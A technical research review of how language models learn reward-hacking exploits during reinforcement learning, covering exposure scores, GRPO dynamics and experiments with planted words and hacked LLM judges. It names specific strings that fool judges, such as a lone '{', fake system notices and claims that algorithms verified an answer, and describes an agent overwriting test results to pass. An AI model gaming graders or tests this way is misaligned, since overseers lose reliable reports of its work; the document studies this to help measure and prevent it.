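GRPO keeps its full speed advantage over plain policy gradient only if its groups are large enough to reflect how rare the exploit is. In groups of eight, an exploit with a propensity p of 1% appears only once in about 96% of the groups that contain it, and at 0.01% it appears only once in nearly all of them. A lone success gets the same advantage in both cases, although the exploit is a hundred times rarer in the second. In Davis and Recht's exact formula for groups of size M, the weight on a success approaches √(M − 1) as p approaches zero, which is 2.65 for groups of eight. GRPO then climbs 2.65 times as fast as plain policy gradient, but the time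 it takes is still proportional to 1/p. The square-root law applies only once p is well above one in eight, when the slow part of the climb is over.

Sampling also limits multiplicative updates. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximizing log p because this gives more weight to rare successes. But the formula in *RL2ML* (2026) shows that this update is zero when a group contains no success, so learning still can't start until one is sampled. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting* counts each unit of training time as 1/ρ rollouts when successes are rare. The number of rollouts needed is then proportional to 1/ρ, even for an update that would otherwise need only ln(1/ρ).

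To see how the two delays combine, suppose there are 256 rollouts per step and each rewarded exploit raises the odds of the exploit, p/(1 − p), by about 2%. The 2% is only illustrative, since the real figure depends on the learning rate, the model and the other rewards.

| Propensity | Wait for the first exploit | Climb to 50% | Rewards earned during the climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 step | 20 steps | 230 |
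| 0.1% | 4 steps | 196 steps | 345 |
| 0.01% | 39 steps | 1,955 steps | 460 |

After first appearing, the two rarer exploits take about 50 times as long to climb as they took to appear, so a single appearance early in a run is weak evidence that an exploit is about to take over. Between the first row and the last, the number of steps grows a hundredfold, but the number of rewards needed only doubles. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that the exploits they studied had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, although they counted a rise of only 5 percentage points as onset.

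### Plateaus and vanishing gradients

The one-logit model has only two outcomes, but real policies choose among many behaviours. A rare behaviour can fall behind others that earn nearly as much reward.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020), studied policies that use softmax to choose among a fixed set of actions. Softmax turns a list of logits into probabilities, and language models use it to choose each token. In one experiment, the best action earned slightly more reward than the others, which all earned the same. As the best action's starting probability fell, the training time needed to find it grew in proportion to one over that probability, as the one-logit model predicts.

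Mei and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any learning rate up to 1, there is a starting policy from which training stays at least 0.9Δ below the best possible reward until time

C / (Δ · π(a*))

Here π(a*) is the starting probability of the best action, Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, and C is a positive constant. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for every action. It shows that some starting policies learn this slowly, but others may learn faster.

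The slowness is never permanent in this setting. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that with exact gradients, a single best action, rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, the shortfall in expected reward after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If c is 0.01%, the bound is 100 million divided by t, which guarantees very little for any realistic run.

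*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and have starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Each action's logit changes in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward, which starts at 0.149. The best action's logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.851, or 0.0085, while the second-best action's rises at 0.05 × 0.751, or 0.038, so the policy moves towards the second-best action. As that action takes over, the average reward approaches 0.9, and the best action, still rare, has an advantage of only 0.1. Training from this start needs over 7,000 updates to escape the second-best action. If the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy reaches the best action quickly.

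An exploit that always works can thus stay rare for a long time if an honest method, or another exploit, earns slightly less reward but starts out more common. Mei and Osband propose an update that suppresses the contribution of responses with below-average rewards, especially rare ones. In its limiting form, which ignores such responses, the bound on the escape time grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the dominant action's probability to the best action's. The proof assumes exact gradients, separate logits, and that the best action has at least 1/K of the probability not held by the dominant action, where K is the number of actions. Mei and Osband also give a counterexample in which the method fails because situations share parameters, as they do in a language model. Where the method works, it should speed up the learning of rare exploits as well as rare honest solutions.

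For language models, the closest result concerns the spread of rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most

6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

L is the length of the response, γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits, and STD is the standard deviation of the model's rewards on that prompt. If nearly every response earns the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when a much better response exists. If a rare exploit with probability p earns 1 and everything else earns 0, STD is about √p.

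The bound limits the gradient but doesn't give the training time, which Razin and colleagues analysed in a simpler case with linear models, inputs that share no features, and a small learning rate. In that case, reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/STD², while supervised fine-tuning takes at most on the order of ln(1/STD). If STD is √p, these become 1/p and ½ ln(1/p), which match the times of the slowest and fastest climbs in the one-logit model.

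They also ran an experiment to separate the climb in probability from the wait for a first rewarded sample. They trained small classifiers on images and text and computed exact gradients over every possible label, so training did not depend on sampling the rewarded one. For some examples, pretraining had made the rewarded label very unlikely. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, but supervised fine-tuning did so quickly.

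On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output all did worse. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. On some datasets, 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual fine-tuning steps gave 96% of the reward from full fine-tuning. This helps explain why the roughly 190 cheating examples in the number game had such a large effect, since imitation can quickly make a rare exploit common enough to get past the range where reinforcement learning is slowest.

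### What planted words show

The most direct measurements of rarity come from Prime Intellect, which trained Llama 3.2 1B to write short texts while secretly rewarding one word. The reward was a weighted average of a visible task score and a hidden score, which was 1 if the word appeared and 0 if it did not. Most of the experiments used prompts with checkable instructions, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas, but the prompt for the rarity test asked only for a story about an ancient forest. Each word had its own run of 100 steps, with a batch size of 128.

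| Planted word | Share of responses before training | Expected uses in the first batch | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

(The third column multiplies the starting share by 128, assuming that the batch size counts responses.)

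Prime Intellect reports that above a starting share of about 1%, an exploit takes off 3 to 5 steps sooner each time its starting share doubles. This is what a multiplicative update would produce. "Midnight" started out five times rarer than "forgotten" but took only 1.6 times as long to take off. Under a 1/p law, it would have taken about five times as long, and under the ideal square-root law, about two and a half times. But the evidence for the doubling rule comes mainly from these two words, because "whisper" started above 50%.

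Prime Intellect says that the relationship flattens below 1% and that an early search phase dominates the total time. The search phase is a plausible explanation, but the times in the table rise more steeply in this range. A fivefold drop from "forgotten" to "midnight" adds 7 steps, and another fivefold drop from "midnight" to "copper" adds 27.

The batch size may explain part of the change. A batch of 128 contains one use on average when a word's share is 0.78%, so rarer words are missing from many batches and aren't reinforced on those steps. A rough check is to assume that every batch containing a word raises its log-odds by the same amount, fitted to "forgotten" and "midnight". The predicted times are then about 27 steps for "ocean", 31 for "copper" and 44 for "Tuesday". The observed times were 44, 45 and more than 100, so missing samples can explain the direction of the change but only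 part of its size.

The starting shares are also uncertain. All six are whole multiples of one in 640, which suggests that they come from 640 samples and that "Tuesday" appeared in only one. If so, the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and the order of the three rarest words is in doubt. "Tuesday" is also harder to fit into a forest story than "copper", which can describe a key or leaves. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes another experiment with wrongly rewarded words, in which how training went again depended on the word.

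Lyu and colleagues found a steeper relationship with language-model judges, with the onset step close to proportional to one over exposure. This is the 1/p law with the acceptance rate included, as the one-logit model predicts for their groups of eight.

The optimizer may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses Adam, which rescales each update so that its size depends little on the size of the gradient. If Prime Intellect used Adam too, and the planted word supplied most of the gradient, the word's logit would rise at a nearly constant rate, giving the ln(1/p) law. In the judge experiments, honest answers and other exploits supplied much of the gradient, so rescaling the whole batch would not have helped a rare exploit that contributed only a small share. Razin and colleagues similarly argue that Adam does not help with prompts whose rewards vary little.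 This explanation is an inference that neither study tested. Mei and colleagues also found that normalising the gradient does not reliably remove plateaus, even in simple problems.

Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden reward varied within groups. In every run where the model learned to use the word "silver", this variance peaked within two steps of take-off, defined as the point where the word's frequency passes 50% and stays above it. At the peak, the frequency was between 34% and 58%. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because a reward that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. The result confirms that the training signal is strongest when the exploit appears about half the time, but the variance gives little advance warning of take-off, because it is only 4% of its maximum when the exploit's frequency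 is 1%.

### Whether any exploit is too rare to learn

Prime Intellect concludes that hacks have "no rarity floor", and that a low starting rate slows the learning of an exploit but doesn't prevent it. The convergence result of Mei and colleagues supports this in principle. Softmax gives every response a probability above zero, and training on exact gradients eventually finds the best action from any starting policy. But an exact gradient includes even responses that the policy never samples. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that, for a prompt taken alone, a success probability of zero stays at zero. A tiny probability has the same effect if the run ends before the first success.

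The planted words were very unlikely to reveal a minimum exposure for learning, because each had appeared in samples before training, a simple check rewarded it every time, and using it took a single word. Real exploits can be much rarer. Before fine-tuning, Lyu and colleagues' policy produced any of 14 known exploits in only 19 of 174,760 responses, or about 0.01%. Even if all 19 had been the same exploit and the judge had always accepted it, the exposure would have been below 0.03 rewards per step. The least exposed exploit to take hold in their main runs started at 1.92, about 70 times as much. If onset is inversely proportional to exposure, a run at 0.03 could need about 20,000 steps instead of 300.

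In practice, the lowest propensity from which an exploit can take off depends on the number of rollouts in the run. An exploit expected once in the 76,800 rollouts of a 300-step run has a 37% chance of never appearing, and if it does appear, it will receive far fewer than the hundreds of rewards it seems to need to take off. An exposure of 1.92 corresponds to a propensity of 0.75% when the judge always rewards the exploit. The LeetCode exploit took off from 0.09%, so the practical minimum can differ about eightfold between training set-ups.

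A longer run doesn't guarantee that the policy will find the exploit either, because its propensity to try the exploit can change during training. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a finding that correct actions can lose probability under GRPO if the policy does not sample them, even while the total probability of correct actions grows. An unsampled exploit could likewise become less likely as other rewarded behaviour becomes more common. It could also become more likely if training reinforces similar behaviour.

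A cleverer algorithm can't always avoid drawing many samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how well a base model covers the behaviour that training aims for. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of a response's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the base model. If the optimal policy nearly always gives a response that the base model gives once in 10,000 samples, the coefficient is about 10,000. Informally, it is the number of samples training must draw from the base model to find a high reward by chance.

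Their lower bound concerns any algorithm that learns a near-optimal policy in every problem of a certain class. The policies are linear softmax models with d features and parameters in a unit ball, the range of rewards is 1, there are at most Y possible responses, and the coverage coefficient is at most C*. Such an algorithm must either check the reward of at least Y/8 responses or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

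min { e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C* }

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. An algorithm can search blindly through the parameters, which takes exponentially long in d, or sample from the base model about C* times. Methods that deliberately explore unfamiliar responses can reduce the number of reward checks, but not this sampling cost. As a worst-case result, the bound does not rule out faster learning when an exploit resembles something the policy already does often.

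The penalty β can also set a starting probability below which an exploit stays rare, however long training runs. Foster and colleagues note that the coverage coefficient can never exceed e^(R/β), where R is the range of rewards, so the optimal policy can raise any response's probability by at most that factor. If one exploit earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the optimal policy multiplies the exploit's odds by e^(1/β). With β = 0.2 this factor is 148, and an exploit that starts at 0.1% can reach at most 13%. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the same exploit can reach 96%, but one that starts at one in a million can reach only 2%.

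These figures don't apply directly to GRPO, which rescales the rewards before weighing them against the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, the success probability under GRPO with the penalty settles at a fixed level above the reference model's. Lyu and colleagues trained without such a penalty, so the penalty cannot explain why their original policy never learned to exploit the judge.

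## How reliably the exploit is paid

A model can produce an exploit thousands of times without learning it if the grader keeps rejecting it. An exploit's acceptance rate is the share of its uses that the grader rewards:

a(e) = P(reward = 1, given that the response uses e)

Papers usually call this a false-positive rate, but the same term often means the share of all wrong answers that a grader accepts, which can be very different. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the judge that so often accepts a lone "{", still graded 97.9% of a balanced sample of ordinary answers correctly in tests by Lyu and colleagues.

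Exposure combines acceptance with propensity. With N rollouts per training step,

exposure = N × propensity × acceptance rate

If 2% of the 256 rollouts in a step contain an exploit and the grader accepts it 60% of the time, the exploit is rewarded about 3 times per step. This exposure depends on the product of how often the policy produces the exploit and how often the grader accepts it, so neither rate alone should predict much about how readily the exploit is learned. Ranking exploits by one rate works only if the other is about the same for all of them.

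The formula also assumes that whether the policy uses an exploit on a problem is unrelated to whether the grader accepts it there. Suppose a judge accepts an exploit on half of all problems, but the policy uses it only on the other half. The formula then gives a positive exposure even though the exploit earns no reward. This was not a serious problem in the judge experiments, where acceptance rates in the first ten training steps stayed close to those measured beforehand.

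### Two judges and a puzzle

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that a judge's test results can be a poor guide to what happens in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a grader that first applied fixed rules to each answer, then had a language-model judge check the answers the rules had rejected. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's estimate of the true accuracy.

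The team then fine-tuned this judge to check answers better, producing R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. Its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 steps of training against the improved judge, the policy began to answer with single symbols or long strings of gibberish, and its accuracy collapsed.

To see whether a test could have revealed the danger, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. The original judge accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish. The fine-tuned judge accepted slightly more of the symbols, 29.5%, but only 10.6% of the gibberish. The team guessed that its policy was too weak to exploit the original judge.

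Lyu and colleagues explain more specifically that each of the 13 kinds mixes many strings, and training reinforces the particular strings that the policy samples. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge. For the bare words "Thought process:", the figures were 61% and 37%. A string's acceptance rate differed from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points.

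### Varying propensity and acceptance separately

Outside a designed experiment, propensity and acceptance can rise together, for example if a judge accepts a format the policy already favours. Lyu and colleagues therefore set the propensities. They chose 14 patterns, each in one fixed form, including "{", "Thought process:", the word "True", a fake system notice and a claim in French that the answer is correct.

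They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with these strings. They split the patterns at random into three groups, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples depending on its group. They rotated these doses in a Latin square to produce three starting policies, so that each pattern had each dose once. A string's propensity changed from one policy to the next, while its acceptance rate with a given judge stayed the same.

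Before training, the team sampled each policy 4,000 times on each set of problems to measure propensity, and it tried the strings on each judge with 471 other problems to measure acceptance. The 36 main runs used seven judges:

- Four core judges each graded all three starting policies on a hard and an easy set of problems, for 24 runs.
- Three further judges, held back to test whether the predictions carried over, graded the three policies on hard problems only, for nine runs.
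- One of the core judges also graded three control runs, whose policies had no planted strings.

An exploit took hold in 12 runs, all on hard problems. The table compares how well each score predicted the results:

| Score | Runs in which it ranked the first exploit highest | AUROC in the core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
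| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank exploits within a run | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploit that took hold scores higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Acceptance does nearly as well as exposure partly because many of the comparisons are easy. A quarter of them involve the judge xVerify, which accepted almost nothing, so any score that includes acceptance puts those exploits at the bottom. Predicting which exploit comes first within a run is harder, and acceptance rates did so correctly only half the time. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity.

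Propensity may have mattered less in this experiment than it does in general, because the planted doses differed only by a factor of 13, while acceptance rates ranged from almost nothing to 90%. In an ordinary policy, some exploits may be thousands of times rarer than others, and propensity would then matter more.

The results also leave some doubt about the exact formula. Lyu and colleagues tried scores that weight the logarithm of propensity more or less heavily than the logarithm of acceptance. All 12 winners ranked first whenever the weight on propensity was between 0.46 and 1.66 times the weight on acceptance, so a simple product fits well, but so do other combinations. The 12 runs also came from only three starting policies, so they aren't fully independent.

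All three runs with planted strings led to exploitation, while none of the three matching control runs did. In the core runs, an exploit took hold in none of the 112 cases at the lowest dose, two of 112 at the middle dose and seven of 112 at the highest. This trend fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.056), largely because so few exploits took hold.

Exposure also predicted when the first exploit would take hold. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the 12 onsets is

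ln(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure)

With a slope of −1.03, doubling the exposure roughly halves the number of steps before an exploit takes hold. An exploit with an exposure of 2 should take hold around step 138, and one with an exposure of 5 around step 54.

Twenty-one runs combined planted strings with hard problems. In 13 of them, the exploit had an exposure of at least 1.92, the lowest at which any took hold, and 12 of those runs led to exploitation. None of the other eight did. The fitted line predicts that an exploit with an exposure of 1.2 would take hold at about step 233, well within the run, but no exploit with an exposure that low did. The line was fitted only to exploits that succeeded, so it probably overstates how readily the others take hold.

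The predictions also worked for the three held-back judges. Five of the nine runs against them led to exploitation, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all five, while acceptance did so in three. The largest of these judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rejected nearly everything except "{", which it accepted on 84.7% of problems. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems. The team did not train against this model because even the most exposed string would have earned less than 0.17 rewards per step.

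Exposure is also consistent with the difference between the two judges. With the same three starting policies and the same hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in only one. That was the only run with the original judge in which an exploit's exposure exceeded 1.92.

### Two exploits at a time

Planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than one would expect by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more policies with only two planted exploits each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In every pair, the exploit with the higher propensity had the lower acceptance rate, so the two factors gave opposite predictions about which exploit the policy would learn.

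In the first of these runs, the judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. One exploit was an assurance that "advanced algorithms" had found the answer to be correct. The policy produced it in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The other exploit claimed that unnamed theorems proved the answer. It appeared in only 0.59% of responses, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. With 256 rollouts per step, the exposures are:

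- **Assurance:** 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33
- **Unnamed theorems:** 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.36

The assurance is 3.6 times as common, which outweighs its lower acceptance rate. The fitted line predicts its onset at about step 82 (e^(5.64 − 1.03 × ln 3.33) ≈ 82). The assurance did take hold first, at step 60.

The exploit with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Each cell below gives propensity, acceptance rate and exposure as Lyu and colleagues recorded them before training:

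| Judge | First exploit to take hold | Other planted exploit | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | assurance: 2.13%, 61%, 3.33 | theorems: 0.59%, 90%, 1.35 | 82 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | assurance: 2.16%, 61%, 3.37 | theorems: 0.39%, 90%, 0.89 | 81 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 2.46%, 69%, 4.33 | "Thought process:": 0.66%, 86%, 1.46 | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 2.58%, 69%, 4.55 | "Thought process:": 0.56%, 86%, 1.24 | 59 | 40 |
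| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | theorems: 1.40%, 90%, 3.23 | system notice: 1.87%, 30%, 1.43 | 84 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | theorems: 1.59%, 90%, 3.66 | system notice: 2.02%, 30%, 1.55 | 74 | 50 |

Predictions based on acceptance rate alone would have been wrong in the first four runs, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the last two. With the same judge and acceptance rate, the model learned a competing exploit instead of the theorem claim in two runs and learned the theorem claim in two others, because the claim's propensity and the competing exploit had changed.

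All six onsets came earlier than predicted but within the 90% range the team had recorded. Before onset, the winners earned rewards at 2.1 to 3.4 times their starting rate, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times in the main runs. They may have faced less competition because the policy had 12 fewer planted strings.

For the six runs, the team trained a policy only if its top exposure was at least 2.5 and at least 1.3 times that of the runner-up. It dropped a fourth pairing because the measurements were too unreliable to show which factor favoured which exploit. The results therefore show that exposure is a better predictor than either factor alone when the exposures clearly differ, but they provide little evidence about near-ties.

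### Earning more than the average response

Exposure counts rewards, but GRPO reinforces a response only to the extent that its reward exceeds the group's average. If the judge accepts a share m of the responses in a group, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(m(1 − m)). An exploit with acceptance rate a then has an expected advantage of

(a − m) / √(m(1 − m))

An exploit's advantage is positive only if the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the average response. Multiplying this advantage by the exploit's propensity gives what Lyu and colleagues call the expected-advantage score.

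The refinement explains the one case where exposure predicted the wrong winner. In a run where a rule blocked the exploit that had won before, the fake system notice had the highest exposure, but its use stayed flat because its acceptance rate of 30% barely exceeded the average of 26%, and the assurance won instead. The expected-advantage score ranks the assurance above the notice, but it ranks the theorem claim first, so it would also have predicted the wrong winner.

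In the core runs, the refined score had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Most of the gain came from easy problems, where an exploit added little because the judge already accepted most responses. This was a secondary analysis, and both scores identified the first exploit in all 12 main runs and all six two-exploit runs.

The average also changes during training. An exploit that the grader accepts 60% of the time has an advantage while the average is 25%, but has a disadvantage once the policy's other responses earn a reward 80% of the time. A score measured before training can't reflect this change.

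### Errors that no behaviour can trigger

Some graders make many mistakes without teaching the policy any exploit. The chance of a random grading error depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, so the policy can't learn to trigger one. A systematic error depends on some other property of the response, such as a word or a format, which the policy can learn to use.

Suppose a policy solves 20% of problems, and the grader accepts every correct answer plus a random 20% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the standard deviation is 0.48. Correct answers have an advantage of 0.64 / 0.48, or 1.33. Every kind of wrong answer has an expected advantage of (0.2 − 0.36) / 0.48, or −0.33, so training makes all of them less common.

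Now suppose the grader instead accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain word, which 20% of them do, and rejects the other wrong answers. The error rate and average reward are unchanged, but a wrong answer with the word now has an advantage of 1.33, the same as a correct one, while other wrong answers have −0.75. The policy can learn to use the word instead of solving the problem.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the random case for GRPO and shows that the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ, where J is the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example above, J is 0.8 and the gap is 1.67. In the paper's model, wrong answers eventually disappear as long as J is positive, and errors affect only how long this takes. Learning stops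 if J is zero and reverses if J is negative. When the team added random errors to the grading of Python problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy switched between rising and falling at about J = 0, as predicted.

In practice, random errors can do lasting harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, found that under a fixed budget, slower learning usually means a worse final model. In Rad and colleagues' own experiments, models trained at J = 0.3 scored 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8 for clean training. The review also cites a case in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

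### "Certainly" and "python"

The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compare random and systematic errors on the same task. A team at ETH Zurich trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Since a program can always compute the right answer, the team could add any error it liked to the grader and still measure true accuracy. Each step had 256 rollouts, four for each problem, and most runs lasted 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training:

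| What the grader wrongly accepts | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of problems. Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers mostly delayed learning, but rewarding a single word could stop it or erase the ability the model started with.

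The two words had different effects because they belong to different kinds of response. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. Soon nearly every response earned a reward, so the advantages shrank to nothing and accuracy stopped improving. With "python", training reinforced the whole way of responding that came with the word. Instead of doing the arithmetic, the models began to write code they couldn't run and make up its output. In one example, the invented result was about −33.05, when the right answer was 79.637.

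The team measures this difference with what it calls conditional advantage. For a trigger t, this is the average advantage of all responses that contain t, calculated from the true reward instead of the one used in training:

C(t) = mean of A*(y), over every response y that contains t

It is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be correct more often than others in their group, and negative if they tend to be wrong. To test it, the team trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase that already appeared in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

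| Rewarded phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that tended to appear with correct answers spread whether they started out common or less common, and accuracy levelled off. Common phrases that tended to appear with wrong answers also spread, and accuracy collapsed. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. Less common phrases that tended to appear with wrong answers died out, and the model learned arithmetic almost as if the grader had no flaw.

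That last result counts against exposure as a general measure. The grader always rewarded "let me verify", so the phrase earned about 15 rewards per step at the start, eight times the threshold in the judge experiments, yet it disappeared. The expected-advantage score fails too, because the phrase always earned a reward, which was well above the early average. Correct answers also always earned a reward, and they were nearly three times as common as the phrase. In Rad and colleagues' model, the most common of several equally rewarded behaviours eventually displaces the others. That might explain why "let me verify" disappeared while a phrase twice as common survived, though neither team tested it.

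The Zurich team also varied the acceptance rate directly. When the grader rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model lost accuracy at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word and learned almost normally.

Comparing the exploit's reward with that of the average response fits the result better than reduced exposure does. Both models could reach an accuracy of more than 80%, and once honest answers are rewarded more than half the time, an exploit that is rewarded half the time has a negative advantage. Halving the acceptance rate only halves the exposure, which on its own should delay the exploit rather than eliminate it. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a conditional advantage that is too low, but conditional advantage depends only on the true reward, so it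 doesn't change with how often the grader rewards the word.

A grader that made fewer errors overall could still lead to lower accuracy. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, accuracy levelled off. The team then made it stricter by accepting near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but accuracy ended up lower, especially for OLMo3-7B. The team suggests that one-sided errors push the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

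A reliable reward also has no effect if the policy can't produce the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the grader had no flaw. In another test, the grader accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range. This was hard for the models to exploit, and in most runs the grader accepted less than 30% of wrong answers throughout. The models exploited it best when the range was around 300 tokens, which is about how long their responses became in clean training.

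### Exploits that are not on the list

The exposure results come from one 1.5B model with artificially raised propensities, trained for 300 steps on math problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues could rank only exploits that earlier research had described. A larger model might find others, and some exploits are hard to describe as a pattern.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied judges that see a problem and a solution but no reference answer. The 0.5B- and 1.5B-parameter policies learned to write fluent but wrong solutions. A 7B judge accepted one that was correct until the end, where it added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31. The judges accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers before training and 47% to 99% later in training, while the policies' accuracy on new problems hardly rose and in many cases fell.

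In Wang's runs, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less by the policy (correlation −0.69). Among the judges of Lyu and colleagues, accuracy was not a useful predictor. The difference makes sense because the exploits in Wang's runs were ordinary wrong answers, which are what an accuracy test measures a judge on. An exploit such as a lone "{" is nothing like the answers in such a test.

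Wang also looked for a better predictor by comparing eight candidates on the first judges, then used the best one to predict the results for three new judges before training. It put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, while the simpler accuracy measure got all three right. The test was inconclusive because a random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six.

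Software tests make a different kind of systematic error, because a test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used a stricter set of about a hundred. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a correlation of 0.80.

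The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the share of rewards that went to wrong programs was no higher after 400 steps than at the start. On new tasks, the models trained with the original tests did only 0.2 points worse than the others. In the largest group of wrong programs that Zhang examined, all 55 were different, and none looked like a deliberate trick. Together these errors earned many rewards, but a bug that passes the tests for one task is usually no help on the next. Adding up their exposures would therefore have greatly overstated the risk of any one becoming a habit.

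## Exploits that take many steps

Some exploits take a single action, such as answering with a lone "{", but others take several. A coding agent might have to find the file that stores its test results, work out the format, overwrite the file and then submit without running the real tests. If only the complete sequence earns a reward, training can't reinforce any of these steps until the policy has taken all of them in one rollout. Even then, the reward doesn't show which of the rollout's actions earned it.

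### Late rewards and rare rewards

Credit assignment means working out which actions earned a reward. It is called temporal credit assignment when the reward comes well after those actions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed rewards and sparse rewards as separate difficulties, and either can occur without the other. For example, an agent might switch off a failing check on turn 3 and then get a point on each of the next 40 turns because nothing fails. The rewards are frequent, but the action on turn 3 earned all of them. If a judge accepts a one-character answer once in a thousand rollouts, the reward is rare, but the answer clearly earned it.

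Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, compared spatial and temporal reward sparsity in a mathematical model. An agent chooses a series of movements and earns a high reward only if they bring it close to a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the agent's starting error and with the number of spatial dimensions, but hardly changed with the number of movements.

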